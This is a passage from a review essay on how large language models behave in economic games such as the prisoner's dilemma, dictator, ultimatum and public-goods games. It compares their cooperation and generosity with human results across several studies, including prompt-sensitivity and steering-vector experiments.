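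Affonso describes a 33-fold decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models, which is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's. He then writes that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". This is wrong, because GPT-4o Mini defected 49.7 per cent of the time and no model could defect much more than twice as often. GPT-5 Mini cooperated about an eighth as often as GPT-4o Mini and defected 93.7 per cent of the time, which is slightly less than double. GPT-5 Nano defected 98.5 per cent of the time.

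The stronger models don't follow either trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 only 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent. Google's rate fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These changes are arguably the best evidence for the second view, because a small change in version number moved the rate by 20 points or more, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for neighbouring versions do not overlap. They also make the next version's behaviour hard to predict, since extrapolating the rise across Google's Flash models would have given the wrong prediction for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

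### The last round

The prompt specified that the game had ten rounds, so the models could identify the last one, after which a partner could not punish them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of its ninth rounds and in none of its 61 tenth rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 55.6 per cent of its ninth rounds and 56.9 per cent of its tenth.

The paper's abstract gives last-round cooperation as 57 per cent for Anthropic's frontier models. Three of the four models are close to that figure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped to 32.2 per cent, but all four are above the 10 to 20 per cent typical of people. GPT-4.1 behaved much like the Gemini models, so last-round defection is not limited to Google's models.

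Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for the Claude models, something they pursue for its own sake, partly because their written reasoning still mentions fairness and mutual benefit in round 10. He concedes that the models may simply not apply backward induction. An even simpler possibility is that they are reciprocating. A tit-for-tat program that ignored the round number would cooperate with roughly 70 per cent of the 13 fixed opponents in round 10, because most of them would have cooperated in round 9. Human partners often start defecting before the end, and a person who responds in kind then defects too. Some of the gap between the Claude models and people is therefore probably due to the different opponents they faced.

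Claude and Gemini faced the same kinds of program, so differences in their opponents can't explain the gap between them. Gemini 3's written reasoning often mentions trust and reputation up to round 9, then switches to words such as "strategic" and "defect". This fits the reputation-building strategy that Kreps and colleagues described.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found similar differences with another set-up, in which models played 20 rounds against scripted opponents. Among Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, behaviour in the last round ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection.

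### Responses to the partner's last move

Affonso also sorts the models by two conditional probabilities. The first is the chance that a model cooperates after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and the second is the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. His supplement defines six profiles:

| Profile | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Example (both rates, %) |
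| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict reciprocator | over 60% | under 10% | Claude Opus 4.6 (92.8, 4.5) |
| Grudge-holder | over 60% | under 3% | Gemini 3 Flash (83.6, 0.3) |
| Moderate reciprocator | at least 40%, but outside the strict limits | less than after cooperation | GPT-4o Mini (67.2, 18.3) |
| Weak reciprocator | 20–40% | less than after cooperation | GPT-5.3 (34.0, 1.8) |
| Unconditional defector | under 20% | under 10% | GPT-5 Nano (2.1, 1.0) |
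| Anti-reciprocator | less than after defection | more than after cooperation | Llama 3.3 70B (14.3, 22.2) |

The difference between models that return cooperation and models that never cooperate is large and reliable. The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro counts as a grudge-holder because it cooperated after 2.8 per cent of its partners' defections, or about 5 of 181 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 8 of 179 rounds. GPT-4.1, at 1.5 per cent, meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

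The second probability is also a poor measure of grudges. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect immediately after a defection, so both score zero. They differ only when the partner goes back to cooperating, because tit-for-tat then cooperates again and grim trigger doesn't. By the thresholds in the table, a pure tit-for-tat player would count as a grudge-holder. Detecting grudges would require looking at how a model treats a partner who defected some rounds ago and has cooperated since.

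### How much depends on the opponents

The cooperation rate of a model that responds to its partner depends on who the partner is. Against the 13 fixed opponents in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, strict tit-for-tat would cooperate in about 79 per cent of rounds and grim trigger in about 67 per cent (assuming that opponents without a specified first move start by cooperating). Against opponents that always defect, both would cooperate in 10 per cent of rounds. The 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore partly reflects Affonso's choice of opponents. The human figure of 37 per cent comes from people who had no earlier moves to respond to.

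This also affects comparisons between the two experiments. From round 2 onwards, if partners cooperated in a share *q* of the previous rounds, a model's cooperation rate is

*q* × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − *q*) × (rate after defection).

For Claude Opus 4.6, *q* was 72 per cent, which gives a cooperation rate of about 68 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model in the first experiment, had partners who cooperated only half the time, which gives a rate of about 37 per cent. With the same *q* as Opus, Haiku would have reached about 51 per cent, so nearly half of the gap between the two models is associated with their partners' behaviour. This estimate is rough because some partners respond to the model's behaviour, so a more cooperative model gets more cooperation back. But it weakens Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative.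 The same adjustment would barely change the rate for GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated whatever its partner had done.

Each frontier model played only one session per combination of game and opponent, and the models didn't all complete the same combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 90 sessions of the cooperation games and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 56. The data are sufficient to distinguish Claude Opus 4.6 (confidence interval 64 to 79 per cent) from GPT-5.4 (40 to 57 per cent), but not to rank the Claude models. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal but did not run those checks at scale.

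In the first of the two studies by de Melo and colleagues, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o played against either a generous program or an extortionate one, which cooperates just enough to keep the other player cooperating. People had already played in the same design. Cooperation depended far more on the opponent's strategy (effect size 0.555) than on whether the player was a person or which model it was (0.046).

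The fixed opponents stayed the same for a whole session, but *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* reports that cooperation based on repetition deteriorates sharply when models' co-players vary. High cooperation rates against one steady partner may therefore be a poor predictor of cooperation in a marketplace where agents keep meeting new partners.

### Is the developer really the cause?

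Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but his figures support this less well than the wording suggests. Cooperation rates range from 39 to 72 per cent for Anthropic's six models, from 8 to 57 for Google's six and from 1.5 to 54 for OpenAI's eight. Across all 25 published rates, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance. This share is inflated because three of the seven developers have only one model each, and a single model's rate always equals its developer's average. Assigning the models to developers at random, in groups of the same sizes, would account for about 25 per cent on average. The supplementary table he cites for the claim lists developers' averages and ranges but doesn't compare the developer with model size or generation as a predictor.

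Anthropic's models share a recognisable style of written reasoning, which is not true of developers in general. Affonso compared the vocabulary of the models' reasoning using a score that is positive when a model writes more like others from its own developer and negative when it writes more like another developer's. Anthropic's models average 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60, while the score for all developers together is 0.001.

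He suggests that the cause may be constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. He acknowledges that the data cannot show this. Anthropic's models also differ from others in their training text, size and much else, and its two Haiku models cooperate at about the human rate.

Testing a training method requires comparing models that differ in little else. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, came closer to this by using one family of open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the first round of a ten-round public-goods game, the versions trained to follow instructions contributed clearly more than the versions without that training, whereas size made no clear difference. This is better evidence that a developer's later training can make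 a model more cooperative, though only for one family and one game.

### Other comparisons put the developers in a different order

Several other studies also find that models differ, but they disagree about which ones are cooperative. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel found substantial differences among seven frontier models over more than 200,000 decisions. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which researchers from King's College London and Oxford entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Google's models were aggressive, while OpenAI's were cooperative. Affonso found the same pattern for GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash but the opposite for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

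*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) also found that an OpenAI model was the most cooperative. Four models each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, and the strategies then competed as programs. High-scoring strategies spread through a simulated population of 12 players until only one attitude remained. When the three attitudes started out equally common, the cooperative one took over in 53 per cent of runs with GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies, compared with 49 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

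Those differences are much smaller than the effect of the prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini's figure was 45 per cent when the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation and 70 per cent when the model first criticised and rewrote its strategies. Unlike Affonso's, this experiment tests which of a model's strategies win, not which one the model would choose.

The results differ most for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It cooperated 19.9 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, but in *The Memory Curse* (2026) it cooperated in 100 per cent of prisoner's dilemma decisions when it answered without reasoning first, however much of the game's history it could see. That 80-point gap is wider than the gap between Affonso's most and least cooperative models. Harsher opponents can't fully explain it, because Llama rarely cooperated in his games even after its partner had. Labelling is another possible explanation,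 since his supplement indicates that the letter standing for cooperation could change from round to round. This might have confused a weaker model and led it, unexpectedly, to cooperate more after defection.

Small open models vary just as much. In Gao and Raffo's experiment, described in the previous section, Google's Gemma 7B cooperated 93 per cent of the time with a fixed partner, while Microsoft's Phi cooperated only 28 per cent of the time, half the human rate. When partners kept changing, Phi's rate rose to 50 per cent, whereas people cooperated less. Gao and Raffo ran no statistical tests. They also told each model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, so these are not really default choices. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable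 conclusion about models as stand-ins for people, though Affonso's summary of it adds that the models need appropriate calibration first.

In Teo's public-goods game, people's contributions declined over the ten rounds, while those of Qwen models of every size stayed flat or rose. The Qwen models didn't defect in the final round even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last, unlike Gemini 3 Pro.

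### The newest models

The most recent models with published results are GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested them alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B in a game with six players. Each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability. An equal share of the 120 is 20 units per player.

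When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every positive level of risk, and Grok contributed far more. The models differed most clearly when the risk was zero and contributing was a waste. GPT-5.6 Luna then gave nothing, while three models still gave 18 to 21 units and Grok gave 37.

Mixing models could make a group miss its target. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B player reached it in only 11 of 30 games, largely because Qwen tended to stop contributing in the last round. However, some of the differences between models disappeared when the wording changed. One rephrasing of the same rules cut Grok's contribution from about 35 units to 21, close to everyone else's. Removing two hints about an equal split raised Qwen's from 18 to 35.

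Huynh and colleagues chose models that a company might deploy in large numbers, rather than each developer's best. As of early October 2026, there were no known tests of GPT-5.5, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4 in these games. These models may not play like their predecessors, since Gemini's rate fell by 20 points between versions 3 and 3.1.

### The first view's reply

Supporters of the first view can answer that seven of Affonso's nine stronger models cooperated more than the human average of 37 per cent. The exceptions were GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The very low rates came from small, cheap models.

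People who hold this view can make a better argument from the opening round than from the overall averages, because no opponent has moved yet. All four stronger Claude models cooperated in every opening round, GPT-4.1 did so in 89.7 per cent of sessions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.5 per cent. The figure for the MobLab students was 45.1 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore started out more cooperative than people did, although its overall rate is slightly below the human average.

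This reply holds for how several frontier models begin a game, but not for how they end it. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 all cooperated more than the students at the start, then defected in the last round of nearly every game, more often than people do.

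## The view that game choices are learned text and not preferences

A third view is that a language model's choices in economic games do not express preferences. On this view, a model that gives away half its endowment has written a plausible answer to a question about sharing, and anyone who calls the answer generous is reading a motive into it. There are four arguments for this view.

The most obvious argument for this view is that the model has nothing at stake. A person who gives away 50 of 100 real dollars has 50 dollars less, but a model gains and loses nothing whether it writes "50" or "0". In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that human aims come from survival and reproduction, while a model's objective is to predict the patterns in online text, so similar choices need not have similar causes.

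The second argument is that a model may be repeating what it has learned about a game instead of deciding how to play it, because its training text includes decades of papers and textbooks about these games.

Third, developers train their models to please people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters tend to like answers that sound fair and considerate. Gao and colleagues suggest that this training explains why models seem fairer and more cooperative than people in laboratory experiments.

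The last argument is that researchers who run many sessions with one model are sampling a single system, not a population. More sessions give a better estimate of how the model answers one prompt, but they don't show how it would answer a different one.

### Roles that change how a model plays

If a model had stable preferences, a short description of its character should not completely change how it plays. Phelps and Russell (2024) tested this in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, using three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. They wrote fifteen one-sentence roles in five groups. The altruistic roles included "a selfless philanthropist" and the selfish ones included "a shrewd businessperson". The control group consisted of "You are a helpful assistant", "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" and no role.

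They combined each role with 30 random sets of surface details, such as the names of the options, their order, the partner's pronoun and whether the prompt was in capitals. This produced 450 simulated participants. Each played a dictator game and several six-round prisoner's dilemmas against fixed opponents. On average, they behaved as follows:

| Type of role | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation rate | Dictator game: share given away |
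| --- | --- | --- |
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

A single sentence changed the average gift by up to 41 percentage points, while the gap between GPT-3.5 and the MobLab students in the same game was less than 10 points. Phelps and Russell conclude that there is "no intrinsic model behaviour" and that each prompt selects one character from a large space of them. They argue that even the helpful assistant is such a character, because developers usually create it with an opening instruction that users do not see.

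This conclusion is too strong for the dictator results, because the prompt instructed the model to make decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier". A person given the same instruction would also play the miser or the philanthropist, and that wouldn't show that the person had no preferences. The prompt also gave the goal as earning money for yourself, which may be why the control group gave only 18 per cent, compared with the 35 per cent GPT-3.5 gave in Mei and colleagues' study.

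The roles did not fully determine play in the prisoner's dilemma either. Selfish characters cooperated 41 per cent of the time, and in the two older versions they cooperated less with partners who defected. Altruistic characters in the newest version cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time whatever their partner did.

The surface details are better evidence for the third view. Phelps and Russell estimated how much cooperation varied between participants in the same group, who differed only in those details and in which of three similar roles they had. A shift of one standard deviation multiplied or divided the odds of cooperating by about 2.7. A participant who would otherwise cooperate 56 per cent of the time would then cooperate about 77 per cent or 32 per cent of the time. Some of the details could reasonably matter, such as whether the prompt asked for an explanation, but most should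 not.

People's choices also vary with who they are. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2026) tested GPT-4o and several sizes of four open model families in dictator games to see whether a model assigned a human profile would give as a person with that profile does. Each trial had a random profile, with traits such as age, sex, income, occupation and personality type, and a recipient who was a friend, a stranger or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards. He then estimated how each factor changed the gift and compared the direction of each effect with findings from human studies.

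Llama 3.1 405B matched the human studies best, agreeing with them on 10 of 14 factors. GPT-4o agreed on only two, and on only four when Ma asked it to predict a person's choice instead of playing as a person. The same factor often had opposite effects in different models, and sometimes in different sizes of the same model. Most models usually gave either nothing or half. Many people make those choices too, but human gifts are more spread out.

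Ma's results support his conclusion that giving a model a human identity in the prompt does not make it behave like a human. They provide less evidence about whether the models have tendencies of their own. A model that gave the same amount regardless of the sex or income it was assigned would score badly on his measure, even though its behaviour would be more stable. He suggests that developers' efforts to remove stereotypes may have had this effect on GPT-4o.

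The two experiments are more consistent than they first appear. The models followed descriptions in which the expected behavior was nearly explicit, such as "selfless philanthropist", but responded erratically when they had to infer it from details such as "married, aged 43, works in retail".

### A game the models had not memorised

Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 money request game because it was one that models were unlikely to have learned in training. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

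The obvious request is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each lower request reflects one more step of reasoning about the other player. Economists call this level-*k* reasoning, where *k* is the number of steps. In equilibrium, selfish players would randomize over requests from 15 to 20, and half of all requests would be for 15 or 16.

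In the original experiment, with 108 people, the typical request was 17, or three steps of reasoning. In early 2024, Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with each of eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Most of the advanced models asked for 19 or 20, which takes one step or none, but GPT-3.5's requests were scattered across the whole range. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one.

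Several common techniques failed to fix this. Prompts that encouraged step-by-step thinking rarely made the answers more human, and neither did profiles of 143 real American participants. When the prompt included example answers, the models mostly copied them. Gao and colleagues compare this to a demand effect, in which participants work out what the experimenter wants and supply it. One approach, further training GPT-4o on the original participants' own choices and reasons, did produce a distribution statistically indistinguishable from the human one. However, this meant the model had already seen the answers it was supposed to predict.

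To test for memorisation, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to write out the instructions for two games, the 11–20 game and the classic beauty contest game. In the beauty contest, players pick numbers, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. The models reproduced the beauty contest instructions correctly 75 to 100 per cent of the time and the 11–20 instructions almost never. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. Since both games call for the same kind of reasoning, the researchers suspect that the earlier successes came partly from memory.

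That suspicion is reasonable, but the comparison cannot confirm it, because the games differ in more than how well known they are. Some models misread the 11–20 rules. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more, not one less, and GPT-3.5 misjudged which requests were safe. All of these models have since been replaced by much stronger ones, which may not make such errors. Also, the game measures strategic reasoning, so a model could have memorised the beauty contest and still have a stable tendency to share.

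Gao and colleagues warn against using a model in place of a sample of people, and the mismatch between the distributions strongly supports that warning. It is only weak evidence that the model has no tendencies of its own, because one person's repeated answers would not reproduce the spread of 108 people's answers either.

For that question, it matters more whether a model's choices change when they should. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English, although the rules were identical. In one variant, a request for 20 also earned the bonus if the other player asked for 11. People chose 19 more often in this variant, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices. In another variant, every request below 20 cost the same. GPT-4 had said it chose 19 to avoid losses, but it did not go lower when doing so cost nothing extra, so its explanation did not describe what determined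 its choice.

### Familiar games in disguise

One could test memorisation more directly by giving a model the same payoffs twice, once as a recognisable prisoner's dilemma and once in disguise. A model repeating a memorised answer should choose differently in the disguised version. Phelps and Russell presented the dilemma as a study of investment projects but had no undisguised version for comparison. Zúñiga Bolívar's tournament included both versions but did not record a model's own choices.

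Phelps and Russell describe a closer test by Lorè and colleagues, which kept the payoffs the same and changed the story. GPT-4 cooperated as much as possible in the prisoner's dilemma when the players were friends seeking a compromise. Its cooperation fell to the minimum when they were heads of rival firms, industry leaders discussing environmental rules or colleagues competing for a promotion. A model that recognised the payoffs and repeated one stored answer would have cooperated equally in every story. But the stories also changed who the partner was, and people treat friends and rivals differently too.

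In tests by Mei and colleagues, GPT-4 split the money evenly as dictator and nearly always cooperated on its first move. Memory of what people do, or of what theory predicts, explains neither result. A model that repeated the usual experimental results would often give nothing as dictator and would defect in most one-shot dilemmas, and one that repeated the textbook solution for selfish players would always do both. Training to give agreeable answers explains GPT-4's choices, but so does a disposition to share, and these games alone cannot distinguish between the two.

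### Replies to this view

One reply is that researchers can study behaviour without settling what motivates it. A biologist can record when a bird shares food without knowing what the bird wants, and an economist can predict that a firm will match a rival's price without assuming the firm has feelings. Phelps and Russell agree on this point, noting that classic definitions of behaviour already cover machines that respond to feedback and use predictions to guide their actions. They support studying chatbots with the methods researchers use for people and animals.

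This reply requires models to behave consistently, but not to be kind. Whether they behave consistently is an empirical question. A finding that GPT-3.5 shares its money is of little use if the model stops sharing when a pronoun or the order of the options changes.

Another reply is that people respond to framing too. In the dictator game, people give less when they are also allowed to take money from the recipient, and they give more to a friend than to a stranger. Most of the models Ma tested changed their giving in the same directions, and eight of ten gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards. Ma lists framing among the areas where models behaved inconsistently, but among these results only the size of the sum had clearly mixed effects.

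Sensitivity to context is therefore not evidence against preferences, since a person who gives more to friends has a preference that takes friendship into account. Shifts in choices count against preferences when nothing relevant has changed, such as when the same rules are translated into another language. People's choices are not perfectly stable in such cases either. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Phelps and Russell tested people with the same set of irrelevant changes, so it is hard to say how much instability would be evidence against preferences.

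People who hold the third view, that the choices are only text, also have difficulty dismissing the differences between models. Affonso assigned his models no characters, yet some almost never cooperated and others usually did. Their opponents account for only part of that gap, so something in the models must account for much of the rest. Proponents of the third view can reply that different training produces different text. That may be true, but whether a model reliably writes "cooperate" or "defect" still matters to whoever plays against it.

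The reply to the no-stakes argument is probably the best of these. Economists worry that people who are generous with imaginary money will be less generous with real money, because their incentives change. But a model that negotiates a contract for a company does not keep the money either, and it reads and writes text as it does in a game. Its choices in a game without stakes could therefore predict its choices in real use, where it still has nothing to gain but other people do.

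However, that argument shows only that a forecast is possible. Johnson and Obradovich found that an OpenAI model trusted people more often when the incentives were real, so telling a model that a choice is real can change what it chooses. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Even for people, the evidence is mixed. Ma cites one study that found a modest correlation between people's choices in such experiments and their prosocial acts in real life, and another that found none.

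### Looking inside the model

All of this evidence comes from what models write. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the internal activity behind generous choices and then changed it. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024.

The model processes a prompt in 32 layers, and after each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret because it mixes many signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates this list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal space, and many correspond to recognisable topics or words.

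Zhang and colleagues gave the model two dictator prompts that were identical except for one word, "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away 49.1 per cent on average under the first and 22.1 per cent under the second. With neither word, it gave 46.4 per cent. (They calculated these averages from the probabilities the model assigned to each amount.) They then subtracted one internal state from the other and scored each feature by how closely its direction matched the difference:

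score of feature *i* = (state under "generous" − state under "selfish") · direction of feature *i*

They kept only features that pointed the same way in eight other pairs of prompts, which used different sums and synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They then kept the 2,048 with the highest scores, or 0.024 per cent of all features.

To test whether the selected features caused generous choices or only accompanied them, the researchers ran the "generous" prompt but replaced those features' activity with values recorded under the "selfish" prompt. Giving fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Most of the effect came from 328 features that were relatively more active on benchmark questions requiring several steps of reasoning than on quick judgements. Swapping those alone cut giving under the "generous" prompt by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts.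 Swapping an equally large random set of other selected features cut it by 0.6 points.

Finally, they combined 655 of the features into a steering vector *f* and added it to the model's state while it answered a neutral prompt:

new state = old state + α × *f*

A positive α strengthens the pattern found under "generous", and a negative α pushes towards the one found under "selfish". Raising α moved the model towards an equal split, and lowering it moved the model towards giving nothing. The same vector worked in games that were not used to build it. As an investor in the trust game, the model sent 16.4 per cent of its endowment without steering, 43.2 per cent with α = 1 and 2.8 per cent with α = −1. Contributions to public goods also rose and fell with α.

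A vector from the dictator game consistently shifted the model's play in the other games. This is evidence against the simplest memory argument, that the model stored a separate answer for each game. The model evidently uses some of the same internal processing across games.

It is less clear that the machinery represents concern for the other player. In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both the amount the model offered as proposer and the minimum it demanded as responder. Generosity would raise the offer but lower the minimum. A norm of fairness could explain both increases, and so could a general push towards larger numbers or towards the middle of the range. Some of the features directly promote words such as "split", "50" and "middle", and others promote "zero" and "0". In a game where the answer is a number, strengthening such a feature may do little more than make a particular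 answer more likely.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this by steering the model on three arithmetic puzzles, where the vector had almost no effect. But each puzzle has one correct answer, so a slight push towards larger or middling numbers might not change the model's answer. A better check would be a free choice between 0 and 100 that affects nobody else. They did steer the model on two such tasks, dividing money between a safe and a risky asset and between now and later. But they included these because attitudes to risk and time may be linked to social preferences, so a change there would not have counted against their interpretation.

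The researchers found the features by comparing the model under two assigned roles, so the vector may be an internal version of the instruction "be generous". Steering with it would then be a more precise form of what Phelps and Russell did with sentences. Steering shows that this activity is enough to change a neutral model's choices, but not that the model normally shares because of it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to remove the features under the neutral prompt and see whether the 46 per cent gift disappeared.

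None of this proves that the model lacks a disposition to share. If stimulating part of a person's brain made them give more, that wouldn't show that their usual generosity was fake. The experiment establishes a controllable pattern that several games share. This is more than a set of memorised answers, but it doesn't demonstrate a preference. The unsteered model gave away nearly half its money as dictator, with no prospect of return, but sent only 16 per cent as investor, where it might have got some back. If it has a disposition to share, that disposition depends heavily on the game.

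### Where the three views disagree

The views make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the conditions. Their supporters have not always spelled these predictions out, but they follow fairly directly from each position:

| Question | If models are kinder than people | If it depends on the model | If the choices are learned text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does generosity survive different stakes and options? | Yes, in most models | In some models but not others | Only while the prompt still suggests a generous answer |
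| Does it survive reasoning before the answer? | Yes, since the model already understands the game | It depends on how the developer trained the model to reason | Reasoning may simply replace one familiar answer with another |
| Does it work with real partners? | People gain from playing with a model | They gain from some models and lose to others | Results against programs may not carry over |
| Does it extend to honesty? | A model that shares should rarely deceive for gain | A model may be generous but dishonest, or the reverse | Sharing and honesty need not go together |
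| Does it carry over to agentic conduct, when a model carries out tasks with tools? | Broadly, yes | Only for the version tested, if at all | There is no reason to assume so without a direct test |

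## Sharing money under different stakes, opponents and options

If language models are kinder than people, they should stay generous when the size of the sum, the other player's identity or the available options change. The dictator and ultimatum games suit this test because only the ultimatum game lets the other player refuse the offer. When the same player makes offers in both games, the difference between them is an estimate of how much the fear of refusal adds.

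Someone who gives 10 dollars out of 100 as dictator but offers 40 as proposer is mostly guarding against refusal. Someone who splits the money equally in both games may think equal splits are fair. A player who offers less as proposer than they would give as dictator is harder to explain, because they are being less generous to someone who can punish them by refusing.

### Ten models in both games

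Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, had ten models play both games, using instructions adapted from an ultimatum experiment by Andersen and colleagues (2011). That experiment involved 916 people in villages in north-east India, where wages were low enough for researchers to offer very large sums. Stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours' pay. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and asked each model for 300 decisions per game at each stake.

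The table gives the results as percentages of the sum. The models' averages cover all five stakes, and the human average covers the four that people played for.

| Player | Dictator gift, average | Ultimatum offer, average | Offer at 20 rupees | Offer at 20,000 rupees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 37.4 | 44.8 | 36.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1 | 24.9 | 8.5 | 28.1 |
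| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.3 | 18.8 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0 | 36.7 | 38.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 25.3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| People | – | 19.4 | 24.2 | 12.1 |

Two of the model names are doubtful. The study's text lists GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but the version identifiers in its appendix are for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

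GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 offered more than people at every stake that people had faced. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always offered less, and the other four offered more at some stakes and less at others. However, the human average here was 19 per cent, less than half of the 40 per cent that people offer on average across ultimatum experiments. Andersen and colleagues had worded the instructions to draw out low offers, telling proposers that the smallest possible offer would earn them the most if the responder only cared about money. The four generous models followed this advice less than people did, but only GPT-5.1 offered more than 40 per cent.

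Only the first five models in the table offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five do not understand the strategic side of making an offer. GPT-4's choices are especially hard to explain as a fixed preference. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that most models favour equal splits in dictator-style games, and analysed such choices with Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion. In that model, a player who is ahead values an outcome at

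own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff),

where β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Giving away one more dollar costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so it changes the value by 2β − 1. If β is above 0.5, the dictator should keep giving until the split is equal. If it is below 0.5, the dictator should give nothing. GPT-4 gave about half at every stake, which implies a β above 0.5. The same β makes half the best ultimatum offer too, because a smaller offer is less fair and no more likely to succeed. Yet GPT-4 offered only 17 to 32 per cent.

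The instructions may explain this result better than a failure to reason does. The ultimatum version contained a whole paragraph of argument for the minimum offer, while the dictator version contained only two sentences. A model that tends to follow the advice in its prompt would therefore offer less in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows this influence. In one published example with 20 rupees at stake, the reasoning repeatedly refers to the instructions favouring an offer of 1 rupee, mentions that people often reject offers below 20 per cent, and goes back and forth at length before leaning towards 5.

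Every prompt also began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated that sentence at the end of the ultimatum prompt, offers rose by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus and 15 for GPT-4, but fell by 7 for Sonnet 4.5. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) question how robust dictator-game results are, since a different system prompt or a slight rewording might change them.

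### Larger sums

In the Indian villages, people offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, from 24 per cent of 20 rupees to 12 per cent of 20,000 rupees. People refuse offers less often when more money is at stake, so proposers can risk offering a smaller share. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 24 people made offers at the highest stake, and the pooled studies described earlier found a much smaller decline.

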